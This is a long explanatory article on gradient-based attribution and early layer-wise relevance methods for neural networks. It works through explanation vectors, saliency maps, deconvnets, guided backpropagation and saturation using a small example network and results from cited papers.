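# Gradient-based explanations and layer-wise relevance propagation

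## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Gradient-based explanations and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring each input feature's importance to that prediction. A feature is one of the numbers the model receives, such as the brightness of a pixel. The list of scores is called an attribution. An attribution drawn as an image, with one colour per pixel, is called a heatmap.

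Such scores can help researchers check what a model relies on. A network can reach high accuracy by exploiting an artefact of its data, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out, and accuracy figures alone do not reveal this. The scores can also help the person who acts on a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where an attribution could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the result.

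### From features to scores

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features and returns one score for each class. These raw scores, which can be any real numbers, are logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P(class c) = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + …)

Explaining the logit can give a different result from explaining the probability. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, so the probability of "cat" is about 0.88. If the logit for "dog" falls to −1, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.95, although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason when generating images typical of a class. Much of the later literature also explains the logit.

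A neural network computes its logits in layers of simple units called neurons. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function in the work described here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) gives a teaching example in which a neuron for "dog" has a weighted sum of about 3.6 and a bias of −5. The total is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. The neuron for "human" has a weighted sum of about 19.5 and a bias of −9, so it outputs about 10.5.

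The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. We compute these rates with the chain rule. If a hidden value rises three times as fast as an input, and the output rises twice as fast as the hidden value, then the output rises six times as fast as the input. If several paths lead from the input to the output, we multiply the rates along each path and add the products. At a ReLU, the rate is one if the incoming total is positive and zero if it is negative.

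Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the output, one layer at a time. A single backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with each input feature, so gradients take little computation even for an image with many thousands of pixels. Backpropagation is usually used for training. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes how it supplies the derivative of the prediction error with respect to each weight, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. When backpropagation is used to explain a prediction, the weights stay fixed and the backward pass continues to the input features.

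### Sensitivity and decomposition

The question "Which features mattered?" can be about sensitivity, meaning which small change to the input would alter the output most, or about decomposition, meaning how much each feature contributed to the output the model actually produced. A decomposition divides the output value into parts credited to the features.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a simple model of an investor's capital after ten years:

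C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

Here x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10) for any amounts. An extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so an investor with money to spare should put it in the second.

Now suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper gives the second figure as $1,000, which is a slip because the parts would then not add up to the total.) x2 ranks first by sensitivity, while x1 ranks first by contribution. Both rankings are correct, but an investor who confused them would draw the wrong conclusion.

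The same distinction applies to images. Montavon and colleagues associate sensitivity with the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and decomposition with what makes it a car at all. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter. Parts of the empty street receive high sensitivity scores because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the classifier's score, even though a bare street is hardly evidence of a scooter. These sensitivity scores aren't wrong, but they are a poor explanation of why the unaltered photograph scored as it did.

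The terms "local" and "global" each have two meanings in this field. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" attributions and contribution scores "global" ones. Elsewhere, as in the tutorial *Robust Explainability* by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), a "local" explanation covers a single prediction and a "global" one covers the behaviour of a whole model. Every method treated below is local in this second sense.

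### Baselines and completeness

When we say that the second investment contributed $10,000, we are comparing the actual outcome with one in which the investor had put nothing into it. Sundararajan and colleagues make this comparison explicit by defining an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The natural baseline for money is zero. They suggest an entirely black picture for images, and a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation for text.

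Other baselines include the average of the data, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Different baselines can produce quite different scores for the same prediction, and Nielsen and colleagues found no consensus on which is best.

Once there is a baseline, one can require the scores to add up. An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

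a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

where x is the input, x′ the baseline and a1 to an the scores. The investment figures pass, since 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 and the capital at the baseline is zero. The gradient, 1.05 and 10, does not pass, and has no reason to, because it does not divide up the capital.

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the output, but it does not determine each input's score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a counterexample. For a simple illustration, suppose an output of 4 is the sum of 6 from one feature and −2 from another. The obvious scores are 6 and −2. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the terms' absolute values instead gives 3 and 1. These also sum to 4, but they present the feature that lowered the output as supporting it.

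### A small example network

In the investment model each feature acts on its own. Neural networks are harder because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. The following network, with two inputs and two hidden neurons, is small enough to work through by hand and already has this property:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

f = 2·h1 − h2

The weights of h1 are 1 and −1, and its bias is 0. The weights of h2 are both 1, and its bias is −2. The output f serves as a logit. The prediction to explain is at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, where h1 = 3 − 1 = 2 and h2 = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so f = 2·2 − 2 = 2.

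The most direct way to measure what an input feature contributes is to remove it and run the network again. With zero as the baseline, a feature's score is the original output minus the output with that feature set to zero. The table gives the values needed.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the input to explain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), x1 removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0), x2 removed | 3 | 1 | 5 |
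| (0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 0, so x1 scores 2. Removing x2 raises the output from 2 to 5, so x2, whose presence lowers the output, scores −3. The signs are easy to interpret, but the scores sum to −1, while the difference between the output and the baseline output is 2. Removing one feature at a time therefore violates completeness, even in a network this small.

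This happens because the two inputs interact through the ReLUs. Suppose we remove the inputs one at a time and credit each with the drop in output when it is removed. If x1 goes first, the output falls from 2 to 0 and stays there, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. If x2 goes first, the output rises from 2 to 5 and then falls to 0, so x2 scores −3 and x1 scores 5. Both pairs of scores sum to 2, but only the second attributes any effect to x2, and the network provides no basis for preferring one order over the other.

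### Faithfulness and the lack of a correct answer

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would trust a false account of the model.

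For real models and real data, the faithfulness of an attribution usually can't be tested directly, because there is no correct attribution available to compare it with. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to write down the right explanation would not need the method. People can mark the part of an image that *should* matter, but the model may have learned to use something else. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore distinguish the features that determine the true label from the features that influence the model's prediction. An explanation of the model has to match the latter, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

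Errors in attributions are hard to trace. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pixels on the leaf received attribution along with those on the insect. The method might be at fault, or the network might use leaves as evidence for butterflies, and we can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Changing the input helps only partly, because removing a feature means putting something in its place, and the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data.

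Even full knowledge of a model may not determine a single attribution. The example network consists of three short equations with nothing hidden, yet it admits several complete attributions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since each depends on different choices about baselines and how to divide credit. Some methods are still wrong under any reasonable reading, such as one that credits a feature that never affects the output, or one that ranks the two investments by rate of return when the investor wanted their contributions.

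Researchers can get closer to a known answer by constructing the task themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so any score on the background counts as an error. This assumes that the network learned to use the shapes as intended, which high accuracy does not guarantee, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Their experiment avoids the problem by simulating the classifier as well as the data. They showed 200 participants explanations that overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and asked them to predict the classifier's decisions. Participants did worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, while the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive.

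For ordinary models, researchers resort to indirect measures, which have grown in number. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counts 41 evaluation metrics drawn from 362 sources.

### Order of the methods

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, preprint 2009, journal version 2010) explained single decisions by the gradient of the predicted class probability, which it called an explanation vector. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to a large image network and displayed them as saliency maps. In 2015, Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

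## What can a gradient say about a single decision?

Before Baehrens and colleagues proposed their method, researchers mostly used feature selection to find out which features a classifier relied on. Feature selection ranks features by how much they help over a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues call this an "ensemble view" and object that it doesn't show which features mattered in an individual case. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. If a feature raises the score for half of the cases and lowers it for the other half, its average effect may be close to zero even though it matters in every case. By their account, decision trees were the only classifiers that already came with an explanation of each decision.

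"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" gives an example with points in a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle. Feature selection correctly finds that both coordinates are equally important overall. Near the hypotenuse both do matter, but near either of the shorter edges the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The paper's method is meant to recover this local difference. It explains the label that the classifier gave, even when that label is wrong.

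### Explanation vectors

The theory starts from an ideal case, the Bayes classifier, which knows the true probability of every class at every point and always picks the most probable one. Write g*(x0) for the class it picks at the point x0, and Y for the true class. The explanation vector is then

ζ(x0) = gradient of P(Y ≠ g*(x0) | X = x), taken at x = x0

The probability in this formula is the chance that the point belongs to a class other than the one picked. A positive entry in ζ means a small increase in that feature makes the picked class less likely.

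Nobody has the true probabilities in practice. For a model that separates two classes and outputs a probability p(x) for the positive one, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of that learned probability instead:

η(x0) = gradient of p(x), taken at x = x0

A positive entry in η means that a small increase in that feature makes the positive class more likely. The entry's absolute value gives the rate of change. η points in the direction p rises fastest, which may involve changing many features at once.

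The two conventions give opposite signs for points in the positive class. The probability of leaving that class is 1 − p, so ζ computed from the learned probability equals −η. For points in the negative class, the probability of leaving is p, so ζ and η are equal. A reader who doesn't check which formula produced a published explanation vector may get every sign backwards.

The size of a gradient entry also depends on the feature's units. The gradient with respect to a length in centimetres is ten times as large as with respect to the same length in millimetres. In their experiments on flowers and molecules, Baehrens and colleagues first rescaled the features using each one's mean and variance, which makes the entries easier to compare.

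### The gradient of the example network

At the input (3, 1) both hidden neurons of the example network are active, so each ReLU passes changes on at a rate of one. The gradient of h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is (1, −1) and the gradient of h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) is (1, 1). The output is f = 2·h1 − h2, so its gradient is

2·(1, −1) − (1, 1) = (1, −3)

Raising x1 by 0.1 increases the output from 2 to 2.1, and raising x2 alone by 0.1 lowers it from 2 to 1.7. Per unit of change, the output is three times as sensitive to x2 as to x1.

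This is the gradient of a logit, whereas an explanation vector is the gradient of a probability. If the other class has a fixed logit of 0, the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), or about 0.88 here. By the chain rule, the gradient of p is the gradient of f multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.105, so the explanation vector is roughly (0.105, −0.315). It has the same direction as the logit gradient and so ranks the inputs in the same way, but its length depends on how confident the model is. If the output were 10 instead of 2, the factor would be about 0.00005 and the explanation vector would be nearly zero.

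Both vectors measure sensitivity, so someone who wants to lower this network's score by a small change should start with x2. Neither vector is a decomposition of the output. The entries 1 and −3, for example, sum to −2, while the output is 2.

### Imitating a classifier that gives no probabilities

Many classifiers do not output a probability that can be differentiated. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, for example, assigns each point the most common label among the k closest training points. Its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

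A support vector machine (SVM) computes a continuous score before it decides, but the gradient of that score can be misleading. With the common Gaussian kernel, the score is a weighted sum of similarities to training points, and it fades towards zero far from them. Suppose the negative examples lie to the left of the positive ones. To the right of the positive cluster, the score falls as a point moves further right, so the gradient points left, towards the negative examples.

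Baehrens and colleagues therefore build a second classifier that imitates the original and has a usable gradient. They run the original classifier on the training points and keep the labels it gives, including any mistakes. On each point they place a Gaussian bump, a smooth hill whose height falls with distance. The estimated probability of a class at a new point x is the total height of that class's bumps at x, divided by the total height of all bumps:

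p̂(c | x) = (sum of k(x − xi) over points labelled c) / (sum of k(x − xi) over all points)

with k(z) = exp(−|z|² / 2σ²). This is a Parzen window estimate, and σ is the width of the bumps. They choose the width at which the imitation disagrees with the original on as few points as possible. The explanation vector ζ̂ is the gradient of the estimated probability of leaving the class that the original classifier assigned.

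Their formula for ζ̂ is long, but it can be rearranged into something easier to read:

ζ̂ = q(1 − q) · (m_other − m_own) / σ²

q is the estimated probability that the explained point belongs to a class other than the assigned one. m_own is the average position of the points in the assigned class, each weighted by the height of its bump at the explained point, and m_other is the same average for all other points. The explanation vector therefore points from nearby examples of the assigned class towards nearby examples of the other classes.

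The imitation learns only from labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label receive identical explanations, even if they compute those labels differently. The imitation also becomes harder to fit as the number of features grows. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the original classifier can label any number of extra points.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, and compared it with the Parzen method. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression and decision trees on product reviews to use at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of these words on average. The Parzen method recovered far fewer, which they attribute to the difficulty of approximating the classifier in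 so many dimensions.

For logistic regression, at least, the errors came from imitating the model, not from the gradient itself. The exact gradient of such a model is its list of weights times a constant, so it is zero for every word the model ignores.

The Parzen method did better in a second experiment, in which Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy and simulated users deciding which predictions to trust. They scored the decisions by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Across four kinds of classifier and two sets of reviews, the Parzen explanations scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7. A procedure that removed words one at a time scored at most 58.1.

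### Flowers, digits and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues tried their method on three datasets. The smallest, the Iris data, gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. The researchers trained a nearest-neighbours classifier with k = 4 on 100 flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, and it misclassified 4 of the remaining 50. A Parzen imitation with σ = 0.26 fitted the classifier with an error of 3 per cent.

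Petal length and width together mattered most in the explanation vectors. *Iris setosa* had smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* had larger ones, so the vectors for *setosa* and *virginica* pointed in opposite directions even though both species carried the same label. A ranking of features over the whole dataset would have put petal size at the top but would not have shown this difference.

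For the second experiment they trained an SVM to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, using 100 images of 16 × 16 pixels. It made no errors on these and misclassified 5 per cent of another 100 test images. The imitation gave a different label from the SVM on 2 per cent of the test images. Each explanation vector has one entry per pixel, so they could display it as an image, as later work did with saliency maps for much larger networks. They also changed each digit in steps in the direction of its vector, without recomputing the vector between steps.

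Baehrens and colleagues judged the results by eye. For many 2s, the vector marked the strokes needed to make an 8 and some existing strokes to remove. One training image labelled "2" was actually a dash included by mistake, but its vector still showed what to add and remove. The results were less clear on the test images, and some 8s never turned into 2s, probably because they lay deep among the other 8s.

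The third experiment, on mutagenicity, allowed a comparison with outside knowledge. Mutagenicity is the capacity of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA, and drug developers need to rule it out. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that depend on the amino acid histidine and detects mutations that reverse this dependence. The test is noisy, and Webb, Hanser and colleagues (2014) cite a reproducibility of 80 to 85 per cent in *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*.

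The dataset contained Ames test results for 6,512 compounds, 3,503 of them mutagenic (*An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*). Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in it. They trained on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested on the other 4,512. Their model was a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs a probability that can be differentiated exactly, so they did not need a second model to imitate it. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, meaning it scored a randomly chosen mutagenic compound above a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84 per cent of the time.

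Chemists already knew of certain substructures that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, called toxicophores, and of others that counteract them, called detoxicophores. The model had no access to this knowledge. Baehrens and colleagues computed an explanation vector for every test compound and ranked the 142 substructures by their average gradient:

| Substructures | Average gradient | Position among 142 |
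|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten known toxicophores | Positive | Mean rank 19 |
| Aromatic nitrosamine, the tenth | Close to zero | Rank 81 |
| Five known detoxicophores | Negative | Mean rank 138 |

The lowest possible mean rank for five substructures is 140, so the detoxicophores ranked almost as low as possible. Aromatic nitrosamine occurred in very few compounds, and too few of those were in the training set. The overall results held on ten other random splits of the data.

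A ranking of averages can be correct even if many of the individual vectors are wrong, and the method was supposed to improve on averages. Steroids provide a more relevant test because they are an exception that the overall ranking doesn't show. Epoxides, which are rings containing oxygen, are toxicophores in most molecules, but laboratory work published in 1983 found that steroids are immune to their effect. The explanation vectors reflected this exception. Among compounds containing epoxides, almost all the non-steroids had a positive gradient for this feature, while almost all the steroids had one just below zero. The two distributions differed clearly in a statistical test (p = 0.00 to two decimals), but those of randomly chosen compounds and the rest did not (p = 0.12).

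Baehrens and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern for aliphatic nitrosamine, which to their knowledge nobody had described in the pharmaceutical literature. They offered it only as a possibility. An explanation vector describes the model, which may have learned something that isn't true of the chemistry.

The features in this experiment also fit the definition of a gradient only loosely. A molecule contains zero, one or two epoxides, and a chemist can't add a fraction of one. The gradient is the slope of the model's probability at the current count, which may differ from the effect of adding a whole group. A substructure can receive a large score even in a molecule that doesn't contain it, which is useful to someone planning a modification but confusing to someone asking why the molecule was flagged.

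### Where the gradient vanishes

The method often works worst on the clearest members of a class. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. Only the horizontal coordinate x1 matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class is highest at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero. The explanation vector is therefore (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that neither coordinate has any influence.

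The gradient normally gives the direction in which a small step of fixed length most increases the probability of leaving the class. When the gradient is zero, Baehrens and colleagues use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, to find the best step. It lies along the Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of strongest upward curvature.

Suppose the probability of leaving is roughly x1² plus a constant near the centre. The gradient, (2·x1, 0), is zero at x1 = 0, but the second derivative is 2 along x1 and 0 along x2. The Hessian therefore shows that x1 is the relevant feature, but it cannot give x1's effect a sign, because moving left or right raises the probability equally.

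Curvature doesn't help where the probability is completely flat, because the second derivatives are zero too. The example network is flat around (0, 1), where both hidden neurons receive negative totals and small changes to either input leave the output at 0. The gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero there. The same happens in any ReLU network when no active path leads from the input to the output, because these networks are piecewise linear.

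For flat regions, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using wider bumps in the Parzen imitation so that it can pick up a more distant class boundary. They tried three widths on an SVM. The width that best matched the SVM's labels, σ = 0.00069, gave good vectors at the boundaries but zero vectors inside the classes. At σ = 0.1, the vectors inside the classes also pointed towards the other class. At σ = 1.0, there were only two directions, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. Wider bumps can therefore give useful vectors where the most accurate imitation gives none, but they explain a smoother classifier than the one that made the decision.

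A non-zero gradient can mislead too. Far from the training data, a Gaussian process classifier's predicted probability returns to 0.5. At the outer edge of a region classified as negative, the probability of the positive class therefore rises with distance from the data, so the explanation vector points away from the data. This vector reflects the model's growing uncertainty, not evidence for the positive class. Baehrens and colleagues consider this harmless when the goal is to find the most influential features, because these vectors are extremely short.

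Outliers also cause problems. A single mislabelled training point can distort the model nearby, which affects the gradient, and therefore the explanation, more than the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues propose averaging the gradients over a small box around the input being explained. SmoothGrad, a later method for image networks, also averages over a neighbourhood.

### How far from the point a gradient holds

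A gradient describes arbitrarily small changes, but people usually have larger ones in mind. In the example network the gradient (1, −3) happens to hold over a sizeable area. As long as both hidden neurons stay active, the output is exactly

f = x1 − 3·x2 + 2

This formula gives the correct output of 5 when x2 is removed. When x1 is removed, it gives −1 instead of the true 0, because both neurons switch off once x1 falls below 1. If x2 rises above 3 instead, h1 switches off while h2 stays on, and the gradient becomes (−1, −1), so raising x1 now lowers the output. We need the network's equations to find these borders, because they can't be worked out from the numbers 1 and −3.

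Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They consider someone who knows the general kind of function the model is, its output at one point and its gradient there. They call the gradient informative if, on a random sample of other points, it can rule out some pattern of outputs that was still possible given the single output.

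The gradient is informative for linear functions because, together with one output, it determines the whole function. It is completely uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the size of the gradient has an upper limit. The proof starts with any function that fits the sample and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained point, so that it has the required gradient there. The neighbourhood can be made small enough to contain no sample points, so the outputs on the sample stay the same. The same argument works for any finite number of gradients at different points.

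If a model's gradient can change only at a limited rate, its value at one point constrains the function around that point. A Baehrens-style explanation of a smooth model may therefore support conclusions about nearby cases, but the same gradient values from a very irregular model would not.

The theorem is about what someone can conclude with certainty, and it allows for functions that training might never produce, so it does not show that gradients usually mislead. Günther and colleagues accept gradients as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data. They worry more about high-stakes decisions, where a person may use the gradient to predict how a moderate change in their circumstances would affect the outcome. There they recommend supplying further information with the explanation, such as how stable the gradient is around the point.

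## How did gradients become heatmaps for image networks?

Baehrens and colleagues had already displayed gradients as images, but only for digits of 16 × 16 pixels. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues did the same for a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection with an annual recognition challenge. The network was convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly it responds at each position.

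### Saliency maps

For a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the class score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image I₀ its logit for class c is approximately

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w is the gradient of the logit at I₀. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treat the gradient entries as the weights of a local linear model and rank the pixels by their size.

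A single backward pass from the logit gives three numbers for each pixel of a colour image, one each for red, green and blue. The saliency map takes their absolute values and keeps the largest:

M(i, j) = largest value of |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j, colour)| over the three colours

A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.5. For their published pictures, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and reflected copies of each image.

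Taking absolute values discards the signs. The gradient of the example network at (3, 1) is (1, −3), so its saliency scores are 1 and 3. These scores show that the output is more sensitive to x2 than to x1, but not that raising x2 lowers the output.

Simonyan and colleagues computed their saliency maps from the logit, as they had for their images typical of a class. When they tried generating those images from the probability, which also depends on the other classes' logits, the results were less distinct. The gradient of the softmax shows what difference the choice makes for a saliency map:

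gradient of P_c = P_c · (gradient of S_c − sum over all classes k of P_k · gradient of S_k)

Suppose a pixel has no effect on the logit for "cat", but raising it lowers the logit for "dog" at a rate of 2. If the probabilities are 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "dog", the pixel's gradient is 0 for the "cat" logit and about 0.21 for the "cat" probability. The probability is better for explaining why the network preferred "cat" to "dog", but its gradient mixes evidence about both classes.

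### Locating objects from the maps

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects even though the network had learned only from class labels. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, then used these colours to divide the image into object and background. They located the object by drawing a box around the largest connected object region. They needed the colour step because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

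They entered this procedure in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, drawing a box for each of the network's five most probable classes. None of the five guesses was right for 46.4 per cent of the test images. This top-5 error was higher than the winning entry's 29.9 per cent, but lower than the 50.0 per cent of the group's own entry from the year before. Both of those entries had learned from marked object locations.

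The result shows that high gradients tend to fall on or near the object. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because GraphCut contributed to the result and a faithful map would also mark any background the network relied on.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a different backward pass to find what neurons in the hidden layers respond to. Zeiler and Fergus chose one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and sent the result back to the pixels through a deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which reverses the original network's operations one by one.

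Most of these reversals are the same as computing a gradient. To reverse a convolution, the deconvnet applies the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally, as backpropagation does. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. Both the deconvnet and backpropagation record where each largest value came from and send the signal back to that position. Zeiler and Fergus call these recorded positions switches. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two methods for each layer type and found that they differ only at the ReLU.

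At a ReLU, the gradient passes the signal back only if the neuron was active in the forward pass. The deconvnet removes negative values from the backward signal, whether or not the neuron was active. Zeiler and Fergus reason that a feature map after a ReLU contains no negative values, so a valid reconstruction of it shouldn't either.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a neuron only if the neuron was active and the signal is positive. Requiring a positive signal removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation being explained. They had built an accurate network without max-pooling and found that the deconvnet no longer produced recognizable images for its higher layers, because there were no switches to tie the result to a particular image.

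Write z for the total that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and R for the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The rules are then:

| Method | Signal passed back through the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

Four neurons are enough to cover every combination of signs:

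| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward total z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal R | 5 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Gradient | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are forms of modified backpropagation because they propagate signals backwards through the network using different rules from the true gradient. In the example network, the backward signals reaching h1 and h2 are 2 and −1. At (3, 1) both neurons are active, so the gradient keeps both signals and gives (1, −3). The other two methods drop the −1, which leaves out h2's contribution. They give 2·(1, −1) = (2, −2), which wrongly suggests that the output is equally sensitive to both inputs.

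At (0, 1), where both neurons are inactive, the gradient and guided backpropagation give (0, 0). The deconvnet still gives (2, −2), as it would for any input to this network. Without max-pooling, the deconvnet's backward pass depends on the input only through the scale of the starting signal.

### Clearer pictures and what they show

Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to improve a leading network. They saw artefacts in its second layer, which they traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. Smaller filters moving two pixels at a time removed the artefacts and made the network more accurate.

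They also checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over three test images. When the square covered the structure shown in a feature map's picture, activity in that feature map dropped sharply. In one image the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A picture of what activates a hidden neuron may therefore be accurate without explaining the network's decision.

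Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods by eye. Guided backpropagation gave sharper pictures than the deconvnet, even in a network trained with max-pooling, and worked equally well with and without switches.

A heatmap's sharpness turned out to be a poor guide to what the network had used. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) made heatmaps for a photograph of a tabby cat, starting from a different class logit each time. The saliency map changed greatly with the class, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed, even though logits for unrelated classes should depend on different evidence.

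Nie and colleagues then proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For each patch of the image, the method adds up the filters that respond to it, all with positive weights. Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it slightly on average, and their other components cancel out in the sum. With enough filters, the sum looks like the patch, whichever class the method is supposed to explain. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough for a close match. The true gradient adds up the same filters with both positive and negative weights, which gives random noise.

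The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because their weights are not random. But the cat photograph shows the same insensitivity to class in a trained network, and guided backpropagation also failed later tests that replace a trained network's weights with random ones.

### Saturation

The true gradient has problems of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU:

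f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no score, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly makes no difference. The zero correctly measures the output's sensitivity to x, but it is wrong as a decomposition of the output.

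Modified backpropagation makes this worse. At x = 0.5, where the output is still rising, the gradient is 1, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both give 0. This is because the ReLU enters the output with a negative weight, and both methods discard the negative signal.

Removing features one at a time can also fail. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs, which can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either input is set to zero and falls to 0 only if both are. Each input makes the other redundant, so both the gradient and one-at-a-time removal give each a score of zero.

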